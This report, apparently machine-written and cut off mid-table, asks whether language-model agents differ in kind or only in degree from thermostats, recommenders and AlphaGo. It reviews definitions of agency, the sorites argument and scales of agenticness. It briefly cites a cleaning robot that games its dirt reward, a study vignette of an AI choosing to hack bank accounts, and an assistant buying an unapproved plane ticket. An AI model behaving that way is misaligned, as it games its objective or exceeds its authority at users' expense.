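# Is the agency of language-model agents new in kind, or more of what older algorithms had?

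## The systems being compared and how they work

In computer science, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result. Researchers have applied the word to thermostats, mail checkers, mobile robots and game players. Since about 2023, technology companies have applied it mainly to large language models that can operate a computer. People disagree about whether the agency of these newer systems is new in kind or more of what earlier algorithms already had.

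This report compares a thermostat, the feed recommender of a social-media service, AlphaGo (the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016) and a language-model agent that someone has asked to carry out a task on a computer. Each takes some input and selects an action. They differ in where the rule for selecting the action comes from and in how much of the world the action can affect.

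### Three older systems

A thermostat has one sensor and two rules. Wooldridge gives the rules in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on software that acts without supervision: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is OK, turn it off. Turning the heating on may not warm the room if a door is open. An engineer fixed both rules in advance, and nothing that happens in the room changes them.

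A recommender system selects which items to show each user. When someone opens an app, the software typically gathers candidate posts and computes a score for each, often from the predicted probability that this person will click, reply or keep watching. It shows the highest-scoring posts and records what the person does, and engineers use those records to retrain the predictor. People choose the quantity to predict, but nobody writes a rule for showing a particular post to a particular person. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine a similar program as an example of a software agent. It scans news sources and shows users the interesting items while selling advertising space. To do well, they write, it must learn what each user and advertiser is interested in, and change its plans when a news source goes down.

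AlphaGo acts only on a Go board of 361 points. One neural network proposes promising moves, another estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure uses both to examine many continuations before the program plays. DeepMind trained the program on records of human games and then on games against itself. The possible actions are few enough to list (a stone on a free point, a pass, a resignation), and the rules of Go determine exactly what each one does.

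### Learning from reward

AlphaGo learned from games against itself by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses the account in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in which the learner repeats a cycle of observation, action and reward. At time step t, the learner receives a description of its situation, the state s_t. It selects an action a_t according to its policy π, which assigns a probability π(a | s) to every action a in every state s. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and returns a number, the reward r_{t+1}. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

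The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return, which adds up all later rewards and gives less weight to the distant ones:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + … = Σ_{k≥0} γ^k · r_{t+k+1}

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the very next reward counts. A reward ten steps after the next one keeps about 35 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. Designers can set γ to 1 when every episode is sure to end, as in Go. AlphaGo's reward was zero after every move but the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so an early move had value only through its effect on a result that might be two hundred moves away.

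In these terms, the thermostat has a policy, its two rules, but no reward signal and no learning. A feed recommender may or may not be a reinforcement learner. If it only predicts the next click and ranks posts by that prediction, it is just a predictor. If engineers instead treat the user's history as the state, the displayed items as the action and later engagement as the reward, it is a reinforcement learner in the full sense. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, writes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that YouTube made this kind of change when it replaced next-video prediction with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

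Someone has to choose the reward, and they can choose a bad one. Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot scored on how much dirt it picks up. The robot can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They recommend scoring how clean the floor is instead.

### From predicting text to acting on a computer

The fourth system starts from a large language model, a neural network that its developers first train to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each position in an enormous body of writing, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This objective doesn't include any of the tasks that users later set. But to predict tax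 guidance, chemistry papers and program code well, the network has to learn much of what they contain, so it brings world knowledge to those tasks. It also learns how people write when they pursue goals. Gwern had thought the risk of a pure predictor behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, imitated agents after training only to predict text.

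Pretraining alone does not make a competent agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes much of the recent improvement in agents to further training inside AI companies, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Since AlphaGo was also trained with reward, the use of reward in training does not distinguish it from many current language-model agents.

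Reid and colleagues say that a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a program that fails its tests. The model produces a short plan and a command to run the tests. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the error message to the model's next input. The model then produces a command to open the faulty file, then an edit, then the test command again. The loop ends when the tests pass or when the model or the software stops it. The model only produces text or similar output, which the software turns into actions. In most present systems, the model's parameters stay fixed throughout the loop, and each step can take account of earlier ones because the model receives the growing record of commands and results.

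That surrounding software is the scaffold. It runs the loop, connects the model to tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line, and often provides memory that lasts beyond a single session. It can also hold back an action until a person approves it. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the "harness" and use "scaffold" for the tools and memory, while many others use one word for the whole. Reid and colleagues also caution that when they say a system "plans", they mean that it produces output we would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying a human-like mechanism.

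### What the textbooks count as an agent

Russell and Norvig give the broadest of the common definitions. An agent is "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators. Its behaviour is then a function f: P* → A, which assigns an action from the set A to every possible sequence of percepts in P*. The thermostat qualifies, although its function ignores everything except the latest percept. A pocket calculator also qualifies, since one could view it as choosing to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig raise this example themselves and answer that such a description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They mean the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

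Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that if all input counts as sensing and all output as acting, then every program is an agent. They propose a narrower definition, under which an agent must be part of an environment, keep sensing and acting there over time, pursue "its own agenda", and affect its later input through its actions. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs at the end fails for the same reasons, but one that watches the typing and corrects errors as they appear might well qualify.

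The thermostat also meets the definition. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge this and accept it as one of the risks of offering a definition. They place the thermostat at the low end of their range, with one or two senses and a single action, and humans at the high end, with many conflicting drives. The other three systems meet the conditions too. The posts in a feed affect what users click next, AlphaGo's move changes the position it will face, and the agent's edit changes the file it will reopen. A language model that answers one question and stops looks more like the payroll program.

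Franklin and Graesser let the phrase "its own agenda" cover goals that a designer has built in, so the test is less strict than the phrase might suggest. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, similarly describes the thermostat as having embedded preferences for a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that it has them.

Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By autonomous he means able to act without intervention by humans or other systems, and he concludes that any control system can count as an agent, including a thermostat. For Russell and Norvig, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts, so a thermostat has almost none. Much confusion about "autonomous" AI comes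 from switching between these two senses.

Wooldridge reserves the term *intelligent agent* for systems that respond in time to changes, take the initiative in pursuing their objectives and interact with other agents. He argues that neither of the first two abilities is hard to build alone. Any ordinary procedure is goal-directed, in that a programmer wrote it to produce a certain result, but it may crash or keep running pointlessly if its assumptions stop holding partway through. It is harder to build a system that pursues a goal steadily while still detecting when its plan has failed or the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

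A later version of Wooldridge's definition, in the 2013 lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), replaces "design objectives" with "delegated objectives". The new wording suits a language-model agent better than a thermostat, because users give the agent an objective with each request, while the thermostat's objective is built in at the factory.

### "Tool" against "agent"

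The contrast between "tool" and "agent" comes from outside these definitions, none of which treats the two as opposites. Parry's *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* recounts that in 1989 the computer scientist Alan Kay distinguished two ways people extend their powers: they manipulate tools directly, as with a hammer, or they manage others and persuade them to work towards the manager's goals.

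*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, established the opposition between "tool" and "agent" in debates about AI risk. Karnofsky's example, which Gwern quotes at length, was Google Maps, which scores several possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. In his account, both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes A. The words became opposites because the dispute was over whether a person or the software should act on the result. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate the two steps, so the same software could run in either mode, and he expected the tool mode to be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

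Gwern replied that the separation would not last. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, then no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the human wins. Nor does displaying an answer keep it from having effects: drivers follow the directions, and traffic patterns change. The feed recommender fits the contrast badly for a similar reason. Like Google Maps it only displays things, but displaying them is the very action that its operator wants performed. (In "tool use", the word has yet another sense and means a program that a language-model agent can call.)

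This vocabulary has led to three positions on the four systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree and assess both AlphaGo and language-model systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Reid and colleagues grant that chess engines and self-driving cars also run agentic loops, but call language-model agents a departure from those narrower systems because the newer agents have general-purpose capabilities. Others hold that language-model agents fall short of agency because they lack something it requires, such as goals of their own.

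## What a difference in degree or in kind would be

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as a tall person and a short one share height. A difference in kind is harder to define. People who say that language-model agents differ in kind from older systems could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Four meanings of "in kind"

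A difference in kind could mean a *missing property*, something that one side has and the other lacks altogether, as a motorcycle has an engine and a bicycle has none. For AI, the claim would be that language-model agents have some ability that no thermostat, recommender or game player has to any extent. Another such claim would be that humans and animals have something that every language-model agent lacks.

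A difference in kind could mean a *tipping point*. Both systems have the same property in different amounts, and behaviour changes slowly over most of the range but sharply around one value. Cooling water from 21 °C to 19 °C changes it little, while cooling it from 1 °C to −1 °C turns it to ice. Ice and liquid water contain the same molecules, so this kind of difference doesn't require one system to lack a property the other has.

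A third possibility is a *property cluster*. The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits biological species, which often have no single defining trait. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. On Boyd's account, a species' traits tend to occur together because something keeps them together, such as common descent and interbreeding. Someone who recognises a tiger by a few traits can therefore predict many others. If language-model agents formed a kind in this sense, researchers could use a few of their features to predict others that nobody had yet checked, and the same predictions would fail for older systems.

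Finally, they could mean a *drawn line*, which people put across a continuous range because they need a cutoff. Courts and shops need an age rule, for example, even though a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change at eighteen. Legislators also need a cutoff when they decide which AI systems a law covers.

### The argument from a chain of small steps

One argument would, if it worked, spare everyone the trouble of choosing among these meanings. It starts from a row of systems. After the thermostat comes one that learns when the household gets up. Then come a recommender that predicts the next click, a recommender that engineers train on later engagement, a program that learns one board game by playing itself, and a program that learns several. Next are a language model that answers questions, the same model with a search tool, and the same model in a loop with a browser and a command line.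 The argument then goes:

1. A chain of systems runs from the thermostat to the language-model agent, and each differs only slightly from the one before.
2. No step in the chain turns something that is not an agent into an agent.
3. So if the language-model agent is an agent, the thermostat already was one.
4. So the two do not differ in kind.

The third line does follow from the first two. If the language-model agent were an agent and the thermostat were not, some system in the chain would be the first agent, and the step to that system would have produced an agent. By the same reasoning, anyone who denies that a thermostat is an agent must also deny that the language-model agent is one.

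But reasoning of this form also leads to plainly false conclusions. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. After enough steps, we reach the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. This is the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"), which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The reasoning also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one away never matters, then a single grain makes a heap.

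The second premise of the chain argument plays the same role as the claim that one grain never matters. Philosophers call this assumption tolerance. In *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, Graff (1997) gives the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If an extra ounce never makes a thin man stop being thin, he will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. She reports that people generally agree we should not accept the tolerance premise, but adds that giving it up does not by itself solve the problem.

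Epistemicists hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Supervaluationists hold that speakers have never settled where heaps begin. They say it is true that there is a boundary, because any acceptable way of settling the question would put one somewhere, but it isn't true of any particular number of grains that the boundary lies there. Neither group concludes that a million grains are not a heap, so a critic of the chain argument doesn't have to decide which solution is right.

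*Vagueness without paradox* (Raffman, 1994) gives a similar example with colours, a row of 50 patches that runs from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. But Raffman proposes that two neighbours both look red when a viewer judges them as a pair, while the viewer can see them as different when judging them singly. Similarly, a reviewer who compares each new software system only with its predecessor may tend to find more of the same every time, and could do so along the whole chain.

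The AI chain may also not be a proper sorites series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) lists three conditions for one. The values must lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring values must differ only incrementally, and the word must be true of the first value and false of the last (or, as with "agent" here, the reverse). Height is that dimension for "tall", but nobody has supplied one for "agent". The chain moves first towards more learning, then towards more games, then towards more tools. At one link planning even decreases, because a Go program that searches many moves ahead plans further than a language model that answers a single question. That link is also hard to describe as slight, since the Go program can only play games and the language model has learned from an enormous body of writing.

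Line 4 also does not follow from line 3. Even if every system in the chain were an agent, some of the agents could differ in kind from the rest, just as bats and mice are both mammals but only bats fly.

If the intermediate systems in the chain exist, there are borderline cases, and a claim that agency began with one particular product needs more support than the product's novelty. Anyone who says that language-model agents have a property the thermostat wholly lacks also needs to explain where in the chain it first appears. But the chain isn't evidence against a tipping point, because a tipping point is where a small change has a large effect. It also isn't evidence against clusters or drawn lines.

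The heap example is limited as a reply, however, because a heap is only more wheat than a few grains. Someone who thinks language-model agents have more of what recommender systems had can accept everything above and say that the newer systems are like the heap and the older ones like the few grains.

### Degrees that contain kinds

Arguments for degrees of agency usually start from the failure of yes-or-no definitions. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, compares a narrow definition with a broad one. Under the narrow definition, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an agent acts only if it does something intentionally, for reasons, and if its beliefs and desires cause the action in the right way. Longin argues that no AI system meets this definition, because its representations come from its developers and do not arise within the system.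 Under the broad definition, from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent is a system that is distinct from its surroundings, actively regulates its interaction with them, and does so according to some norm or goal. Longin argues that every AI system meets this definition, because each is distinguishable by its hardware or software, uses computing resources to affect its environment, and has a goal such as reducing error or increasing reward.

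So the narrow definition covers nothing and the broad one covers everything, and neither reflects the difference people sense between a humanoid robot and a piece of diagnostic software. Longin proposes a scale with the broad definition at the bottom, the narrow one at the top and other sets of criteria in between. For a middle level, he suggests a minimal theory of mind, an ability that researchers had used to explain how children and primates succeed at tasks about what others believe. A system at this level can work out which goal a movement is directed at, register where it encountered an object, and act as if the object were still there. Longin thought few systems of the time qualified.

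Longin's case relies heavily on intuition. A defender of the broad definition could answer that the robot and the diagnostic software differ in many ways, but not in agency. His scale is also less smooth than the word "gradual" suggests. He calls it discrete, and each level is a set of criteria that a system either meets or doesn't. Two systems at different levels therefore differ in degree on his scale, but one may also lack a property that the other has.

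*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses three separate ladders to grade how a system generates actions (reactive, stateful, epistemic), how it models outcomes (association, intervention, counterfactual) and how it adapts (contextual, parametric, reflective). An autonomous car and a robotic gripper share a rung on the first two ladders, since both act on an estimated state of their surroundings and model what their own movements will bring about. They differ in how they adapt. The car adjusts its driving to conditions, while the gripper updates the parameters of its policy after a success or failure. The ladder for outcomes shows most clearly how a scale of degrees can contain differences in kind, because knowing that things occur together, however many of them a system knows about, does not by itself tell it what would follow from changing one of them.

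Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, more directly criticise yes-or-no definitions, which they call threshold conceptions. These definitions use a single sharp criterion, or set of criteria, to separate agents from everything else. A threshold in this sense differs from a tipping point, which concerns a change in behaviour. They object that definitions based on adult human psychology have trouble accounting for infants, bonobos and people with certain cognitive disabilities, whom most of us recognise as agents.

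Their other objection is practical. Suppose a Tesla crashes while its autopilot is on. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, an investigator has to know which decisions the software made and how competent it was in that setting, which may be high on an open highway and low in a crowded city centre. The investigator can't learn any of this from the verdict that a car is not an agent. Symons and Abumusab want to distinguish kinds of agency as well as degrees, and by a kind they mean agency in some domain. The same car may be very capable in space and time but have almost no social agency. It may not recognise, for example, that when an ambulance has to get through a narrow street, pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to edge onto the pavement, while pedestrians in San Francisco may be alarmed if it does.

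This is a good argument for recording more than a yes or a no, but a weaker one for the claim that no threshold exists, since a real boundary could be inconvenient for ethics. Symons and Abumusab themselves adopt what looks like a very low threshold, Barandiaran's three conditions for minimal agency, by which a gliding bird is an agent and a drifting cloud is not. In a reply, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a higher threshold and insist on a "categorical difference" between having agent-like qualities and having agency.

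### Seven capacities and the clusters they might form

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, give up the single scale. In a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat each agent as a point in a space with several dimensions, and begin with seven:

- representation of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it;
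- goal-directedness, the capacity to have or acquire goals and direct resources at them;
- expectation, which combines representation and goals to give each available behaviour an expected value;
- decision-making, the selection and starting of a behaviour on that or another basis;
- planning and self-monitoring across a sequence of actions;
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened;
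- autonomy, the exercise of the other six more or less without outside control.

A system's position on these dimensions is its agency profile. A sponge larva has a low one. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust also has a low one. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to being an agent. They call the larva fundamentally different from a grain of sand, even if a current carried the grain along the same path, because only the larva's movement is best explained by referring to a task.

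Chai and Railton call the seven capacities together a "functional kind", meaning that when the capacities occur in one system, they work in coordination and let it pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. The capacities belong together because of what they accomplish jointly. Boyd's clusters hold together for a different reason. A tiger's traits, for example, stay together because of descent, whether or not its stripes help its teeth work.

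The functional kind does not obviously separate new systems from old ones. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess and Go by playing against itself without human games, and its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. Within a game it represents positions, evaluates them, looks ahead, chooses moves and learns, so it seems to have some measure of all seven capacities. The functional kind therefore includes both AlphaZero and language-model agents, but excludes a grain of sand.

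A break between older and newer systems would have to appear as separate clusters of points in Chai and Railton's space. They suggest that such clusters might correspond to types of agent, and they distinguish specialists such as AlphaGo from generalists that developers build on pretrained models. They also contrast early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts, with an agent that, when a user asks for a cinema ticket, looks up showings and reviews, considers the user's tastes and buys one. These distinctions are plausible candidates for clusters, but Chai and Railton assign no scores and plot no systems, so the clusters remain a suggestion. Some clustering would also appear by definition, because expectation combines representation and goals, and a system cannot score well on it without both.

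### What each meaning would need as evidence

To show that language-model agents differ in kind from older systems, researchers would have to name a property that the older systems lack and test for it fairly. If they tested AlphaGo with questions in English, its failure would show only that it can't process English. The test would have to find the property in language-model agents and no trace of it in the older systems. If AlphaGo had the property even slightly, the difference would be one of degree. A theory of agency with many dimensions leaves room for a difference in kind. The philosopher Luca Ferrero, whom Symons and Abumusab quote, raises the possibility that some dimensions of agency apply only to more complex organisms.

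To show a tipping point, researchers would need measurements across a range of some quantity, such as the amount of training, that show slow change, then steep change, then slow change again. They would also have to rule out a jump caused by their scoring method. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its chance of success at each step is p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is p²⁰, which is about 12 per cent at p = 0.9, 36 per cent at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99. A user would see the system suddenly become useful, while an engineer who measured single steps would see a modest improvement. Both would be right, and whether this counts as a difference in kind depends on whether the claim was about finished tasks or about the abilities behind them.

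To test for a cluster, researchers would need data on many systems, old and new, with a separate score on each dimension. If there is a cluster, the systems should fall into groups with few cases in between, and membership of a group should predict features that weren't used to define it. Researchers would also want to know why the features occur together. If pretraining on text produces several of them at once, that would be the sort of mechanism Boyd had in mind. If the systems resemble one another mainly because companies copied the same product design, the grouping could disappear once the designs change.

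Someone who draws a line between two kinds of system needs a purpose for it, and evidence that it serves that purpose better than another line would. For instance, a regulator might show that systems able to spend money without approval cause losses that existing rules do not cover. A discovery about how the systems work inside would not refute that line, but it could give the regulator a reason to move it.

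## The argument that agency comes in degrees

Much recent work that grades AI systems by how agentic they are builds on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). Its 22 authors were writing for researchers who study the harm that algorithms do in areas such as policing, health care and recommendations. They wanted those researchers to prepare for systems that receive a task without instructions for carrying it out, and they declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. Their approach supports this argument:

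1. How much of an agent a system is depends on several features.
2. Each feature comes in degrees.
3. Recommender systems, game-playing programs and other older systems have some of these features to some degree.
4. So those systems are already partly agentic, and language-model agents differ from them by having more.

Chan and colleagues call the property agency, though they say they do not mean consciousness or moral agency. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) calls it agenticness, because "agency" usually suggests a being that acts intentionally within a social or moral framework. "Agenticness" is narrower and fits the argument better.

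### The four characteristics

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agenticness, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished".
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
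- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-horizon planning* (they write "long-term planning") is the degree to which its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

Goal-directedness in this sense depends on how the system behaves, and computer scientists have tried to turn the phrase "acts as if" into a formal measure. The last clause of the definition of planning makes it broader than it first appears. Under a literal reading, a program that prints tide tables for the next ten years scores high on planning, although it decides nothing.

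Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agenticness with the task of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, click on related works, read the papers, look through their bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. Given only the topic, a more agentic system would look through related work on the internet by itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model with access to a web browser, could do this to some extent. According to Chan and colleagues, the user of a more agentic system would neither need to specify which papers were relevant nor be able to.

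Underspecification rises most in this example, because one topic replaces dozens of small instructions. Planning rises too, since each search can depend on what the earlier papers cited. Directness of impact rises less, because although no one intervenes between searches, the result is still a document that changes little until someone reads it. Goal-directedness may not rise at all. A search engine trained to rank pages by relevance already has a quantifiable objective, and it is harder to say which quantity a good literature review maximises. So one system can be more agentic than another without ranking higher on all four characteristics.

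The list draws heavily on principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about delegation. A principal, such as the owner of a company, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager. The manager acts on the owner's behalf, often over a long period, and the owner does not say how to do the work. The two have different incentives and information. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents.

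### Who answers for what the system does

If a company delegates a task to an AI system without telling it how to do the task, the company can say that the system caused any harm. For this reason, some writers call AI agency a myth that hides human responsibility. Chan and colleagues share this worry, but they chose the word "agency" to counter the view that designers fully control what their systems do. People who hold that view are unlikely to look for harm that nobody planned. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from responsibility. An employee is an agent, but a court can hold the employer liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm.

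This reply concerns where responsibility ought to lie, but people might still blame companies and users less when a system seems more like an agent. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this on British and American participants, who read about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In a third, the AI also chose the goal. About fifty people read each version and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

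When the user ordered the hacking, the average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI chose the method, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose the goal (49 and 73). The user was therefore blamed less when the request was underspecified. But the user in the second version had only asked for money, so some of the fall probably reflects a more innocent request.

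The results for developers count against the objection, because people who saw the AI as a cause did not excuse the company that built it. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the losses. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user but had little effect on their ratings of the AI. The experiments varied what each party did but not what the AI was called, so they cannot show whether the word "agentic" shifts blame by itself.

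More agenticness may still make it harder to decide who should answer for a harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to delegate the shopping, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Since each of them can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

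### Whether the argument makes agency too cheap

For the third step of the argument, Chan and colleagues can point to many systems that predate language-model agents. Designers of game-playing programs set the goal and a method of learning, but don't specify how to win. AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games against Lee Sedol confused observers, and Chan and colleagues cite it as evidence that a system with more freedom over its methods can find solutions people would not have found. By 2023, companies had also used reinforcement learning outside games. Google used it to control cooling in data centres, Amazon used it in its supply chain, and Meta, YouTube and Spotify used it in their recommenders.

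But the thermostat also counts as partly agentic, because it has two of the four characteristics. It switches the heating on without anyone's help, and it acts as if someone had designed it to keep a room at a set temperature. It lacks the other two, since it can't choose its methods and doesn't plan. Franklin and Graesser had complained that broad definitions turned every program into an agent, and a scale with no lower limit seems to have the same problem.

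A defender can accept the result and say that it does little harm to the argument. A mouse has some height without being tall. On this reading, "partly agentic" means only that a system scores above zero, and the interesting questions are how high it scores and on which characteristic. But then we learn very little from the third step. If thermostats are partly agentic too, we can't infer from recommenders being partly agentic that they resemble language-model agents in any important way.

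Bent instead sets minimum conditions for agency and grades only the systems that meet them. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, and keep a representation of that environment between interactions. It must also pursue goals by planning and acting over several steps, and the goals must adapt to the environment instead of being fixed optimisation targets. These conditions exclude the thermostat and a basic chatbot. A strict reading also excludes AlphaGo, whose target never changes, and a recommender that always maximises predicted clicks. That reading would settle the dispute about older systems by definition, without comparing them with newer ones.

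*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) sets a much lower requirement. A system is an agent only if it is minimally goal-directed, meaning that there are states it tends towards in many different situations and restores when something disturbs them. Whether it has such goals depends on whether attributing them helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A table fails because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator because it doesn't continually seek out or maintain any state. A chess engine passes, since we can sometimes predict its moves better by supposing that it aims to capture the queen. A thermostat would seem to pass too, so Dung's requirement only partly meets the objection.

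*The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopts the characteristics that Chan and colleagues describe, but applies the word "agentic" only to systems that combine them "to some significant degree", which leaves room for judgement about what is significant.

A separate weakness in the step from 3 to 4 is that sharing some features with an agent makes a system partly an agent only if the list of features is complete. A bicycle has wheels, brakes and a saddle like a motorcycle, but it is not partly motorised. Someone who thinks that agency also requires acting for reasons, for example, can accept every score that Chan and colleagues would give a recommender and still deny that it has any agency. The same person could also deny that language-model agents have any.

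### The factory robot

Chan and colleagues say of many factory robots that "they are autonomous but do not have agency", which fits badly with their own approach. Following the roboticist George Bekey, they define autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. These robots are highly autonomous, they write, but work strictly inside the factory, and their actions affect only the intended outcome, such as the product.

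A welding robot that follows a programmed path has high directness of impact, because it welds without a person's help, but its underspecification and planning are close to zero. If agenticness were the sum of the scores, the robot would have a moderate amount. It would have none only if the characteristics combined in some other way, such as multiplication, where a zero on one characteristic makes the total zero. Multiplication would fit the statement that the characteristics matter "particularly in combination", and it would also exclude the thermostat. But a recommender that only predicts the next click does no planning either, so it would also get a zero, and the argument would lose one of its main examples.

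When Chan and colleagues discuss the robot, however, their reasons are that it is confined to the factory and has only intended effects, not that its task is less underspecified. AlphaGo is confined to a Go board and changes only the position on it, yet they use it to illustrate what more agentic systems can do. If confinement removes agency from the robot, it should remove it from AlphaGo too.

Perhaps they used "directness of impact" to mean both how little human intervention a system needs and how much of the world its actions can reach. The welding robot scores high on the first and low on the second, but their definition mentions only the first. Or perhaps "do not have agency" loosely meant "have little agency". That would remove the conflict but leave readers with no rule for combining the four characteristics.

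### Other lists of dimensions

Dung describes each system along five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a more demanding level. To reach the demanding level of goal-directedness, a system must represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and choose an action by calculating from both. A system that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded does not reach this level. Experimenters test animals for the difference by making a food unpleasant and observing whether the animal stops working for it.

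For Dung, a system needs to be able to start acting without a prompt to have any autonomy. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, while the software that controls a video-game character acts continuously. Beyond that minimum, a system is more autonomous the more it relies on learning, as in Russell and Norvig's sense of the word. Efficacy is the directness of a system's impact. It is absent when a person has to carry out whatever the system suggests, low when a person supervises and assists, and high when the system acts successfully on the physical world on its own. Dung takes the notion of planning from Chan and colleagues but adds that the system must have learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others, which reinforcement learning normally teaches.

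The fifth dimension is intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes a demanding criterion, under which a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Davidson's narrow definition of agency requires the ability to act for reasons. Dung treats it as one of five dimensions, so a system without it can still be a limited sort of agent.

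Shavit and colleagues measure agenticness by how well a system can adapt and reach complex goals in complex environments with little human supervision. They divide agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution, and see no clear line between agents and a model such as GPT-4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign levels from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions. Autonomy follows the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, from full dependence on a person to operation without oversight. Efficacy combines the size of a system's effects with where they occur: in a simulation, in a setting where people carry out what the system proposes, or in the physical world. Small effects in the physical world count as 3, as do intermediate effects through people. Goal complexity starts with a single goal pursued directly. A system reaches 4 when it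 can balance and sequence many subgoals, and 5 when it can also generate its own goals without limit. Generality ranges from mastery of one task, such as a game, to mastery of every human cognitive task.

They apply the levels to four systems, which gives these agency profiles:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
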